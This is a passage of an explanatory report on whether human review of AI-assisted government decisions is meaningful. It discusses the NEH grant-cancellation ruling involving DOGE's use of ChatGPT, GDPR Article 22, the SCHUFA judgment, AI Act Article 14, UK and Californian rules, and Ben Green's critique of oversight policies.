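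They had also pressured McDonald. The day before, Fox had told him that pressure was coming "from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested" in staying on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the agency's official system.

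McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". But he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not, and he said several of the stated reasons made no sense. McMahon concluded that McDonald could recommend sparing a grant but could not overrule DOGE, and called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". By the criteria for meaningful oversight, McDonald had some competence and some of the evidence, but no authority to change the outcome.

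An approve-only rule would not have helped, because two people had chosen the grants to cancel and a third person's name was on the letters.

The plaintiffs learned about ChatGPT only because the court ordered the government to search more fully for records. The government had first produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned AI. After the order, it produced about 3,700 more. Few applicants can expect that much disclosure, and Canadian visa applicants have struggled to get even basic evidence about officers' tools.

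### What the judgment decided

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds:

- Free speech: the government had cancelled grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked, or with the Biden administration.
- Equal protection: it had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants. ChatGPT said yes to a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, for example, but no to one for veterans and others in West Texas.
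- Lack of authority: Congress gave control of the grants to the NEH's chair and gave DOGE no power over them.

The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. When the government adopts a model's classifications in an official action, those classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution. The ruling does not settle how carefully a person has to check the model's work.

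The first two grounds did not depend on the quality of the review. McMahon stressed that it made no difference whether a DEI label was correct. If a panel of historians had read every application in full and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, the free-speech and equal-protection problems would have remained. The third ground does concern oversight, because the court considered who had actually made the decisions, regardless of who had signed them. The Government Accountability Office took a similar approach when it found that Medicare's AI pilot had in effect transferred decisions to private companies.

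The plaintiffs' claim most relevant to permit offices was that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had made it doubtful that this court could hear such a claim about grants. McMahon did not rule on it because the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds. The judgment therefore does not establish how much of a file an official must read, and it does not forbid agencies from using AI.

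McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July and must comply with the ruling in the meantime, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the NEH has begun restoring the grants. The plaintiffs filed a separate appeal in August 2025 over the agency's closed programmes and staff cuts, according to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026).

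### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the person has explicitly consented, when the decision is necessary for a contract, or when a law with suitable safeguards authorises the decision. It belongs only to individuals, so a visa applicant has it but a company applying for a discharge permit does not.

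An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the software produces. Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, oversight should be meaningful, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An official with 40 seconds per file would have trouble meeting that standard, although the guidelines set no minimum time.

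The European Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

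The European court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the law would leave a gap, because the lender could say a person had made the decision but be unable to explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but say it had made no decision.

Suppose software marks some visa applications as doubtful and officers refuse 97% of them. Under the court's reasoning, the mark could count as the decision, even though an officer signs each refusal. But officers might also refuse so many because the software is accurate. The office could test this by falsely marking some sound applications. If officers refused most of those too, that would be strong evidence that they were drawing strongly on the mark.

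SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so it is less certain how the ruling applies when one office both produces and uses the score. The reasoning seems to carry over, since producing the score in-house leaves the applicant no better off.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people after an organisation has automated a decision. The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the design and use of certain systems. Its Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

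Article 14 also names automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This description is broad enough to include complacency. The Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. Since instructions did not prevent automation bias in experiments, an on-screen warning may meet this requirement without changing what reviewers do. The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

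The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities examine visa applications or decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. It does not include ordinary building permits. Some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt, provided they do not profile people. A tool that checks whether applications are complete might qualify. A developer might also describe triage as preparatory, although assigning an application to light-touch review can largely determine how carefully anyone reads it.

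No visa office has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as visas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

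### The British and Californian rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

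Failing this test does not usually make a decision unlawful. An organisation can generally automate a significant decision if it provides safeguards, except where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, challenge it and have a human step in. The British approach lets an office be honest that a decision is automated, instead of paying someone to approve it without reviewing it.

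The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, says in its guidance on AI that for a review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available information and be able to reject the recommendation. A reviewer who routinely applies the recommendation does not meet that description.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower but more concrete. It bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide medical necessity, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

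The Californian rule therefore specifies both who the expert must be and what the expert must consider. A doctor who rejected claims in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could not plausibly have considered each patient's history. But the bill sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to measure whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. The ban on delay could also be hard to apply to triage, since software that sends a patient's request to a slow queue has arguably delayed that patient's care.

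### Would an expert who reads only flagged files pass?

Suppose software approves every unflagged file, while a qualified expert reads each flagged file in full and may approve or refuse it. The table shows how each rule would probably apply. Courts have decided few cases on these points, so some answers are uncertain.

| Rule | Flagged files, which the expert reads | Unflagged files, which nobody reads |
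|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Pass, unless the expert draws too strongly on the flag | Automated approvals, which may need an exception such as a law that allows them |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably pass, if the expert is trained and can override the software | Uncertain, because overseers must be able to notice when the system goes wrong |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | Pass, if the expert weighs the whole case | Solely automated, but usually allowed with safeguards |
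| California, SB 1120 | Pass, if a clinician considers the patient's records | Probably allowed, since the ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care |

The expert would mostly pass, unless "reading flagged files" means reading only the flagged points within them. A clinician who checked one flagged test result and ignored the rest of the patient's history would break the Californian rule, and the British and European guidance both call for considering all the relevant information. An expert who read whole files but almost always followed the flag would still have a problem under the SCHUFA ruling.

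Unflagged files cause less legal trouble because three of the four rules mainly protect the person the decision is about. An applicant who gets a visa or a treatment in seconds has little reason to complain. But if software approves a house with a weak beam, the people at risk are its future residents, and data protection law gives them no right to have a person review the drawings.

The AI Act is different because Article 14 also aims to reduce risks to health and safety. An overseer who never opens an unflagged file can hardly notice that the software has begun to miss a whole kind of defect. Re-reading a random sample of those files would be a sensible way to meet the oversight duty, but Article 14 does not explicitly require this. An office using software to approve building plans may also fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

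### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Rules like these may do harm even when offices follow them, according to the legal and technology scholar Ben Green. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that people must keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can provide the required oversight. The experimental evidence suggests they often can't.

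The second step of the argument is more troubling. An oversight rule does not improve a flawed tool, but policymakers who believe that a person will catch the mistakes may allow a tool they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. The vendor can then say that its product only advises, and the agency can blame the employee who signed.

Green proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

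Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person, who may also be there to explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. An official who is poor at spotting a wrong score might still be good at listening to someone whose visa has been refused. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to specify which job the person has and to design the system so that the person can do it. Their argument is a fair correction to any claim that oversight is useless, but it doesn't solve the problem for a permit office that relies on its reviewers to find unsafe staircases.

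A different reply accepts that human overseers are unreliable and tries to design institutions that compensate. Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), borrows from democratic theory, where citizens limit officials' power instead of simply trusting them. Overseers might have to justify their decisions, make them collectively or serve for limited periods. But as the lenient quality reviews at the veterans' appeals board showed, adding more reviewers helps only if someone checks their work too.

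The good results of the Swedish breast-screening trial are better evidence against a broad version of Green's first claim. But the trial also supports Green's proposal, because the researchers tested the people and software together before recommending the method for routine use.

Green's requirement would take time and money, and a small town's permit office could not run a large trial. Public approval could also become a formality, or delay a useful tool for years. A lighter version would require evidence in proportion to the risk. An office with a completeness checker might only need to compare the tool's results with its staff's for a few weeks. An office that wanted its engineers to skip unflagged structural drawings would first have to show how many defects the software misses in them, and how many of those the engineers would have caught.
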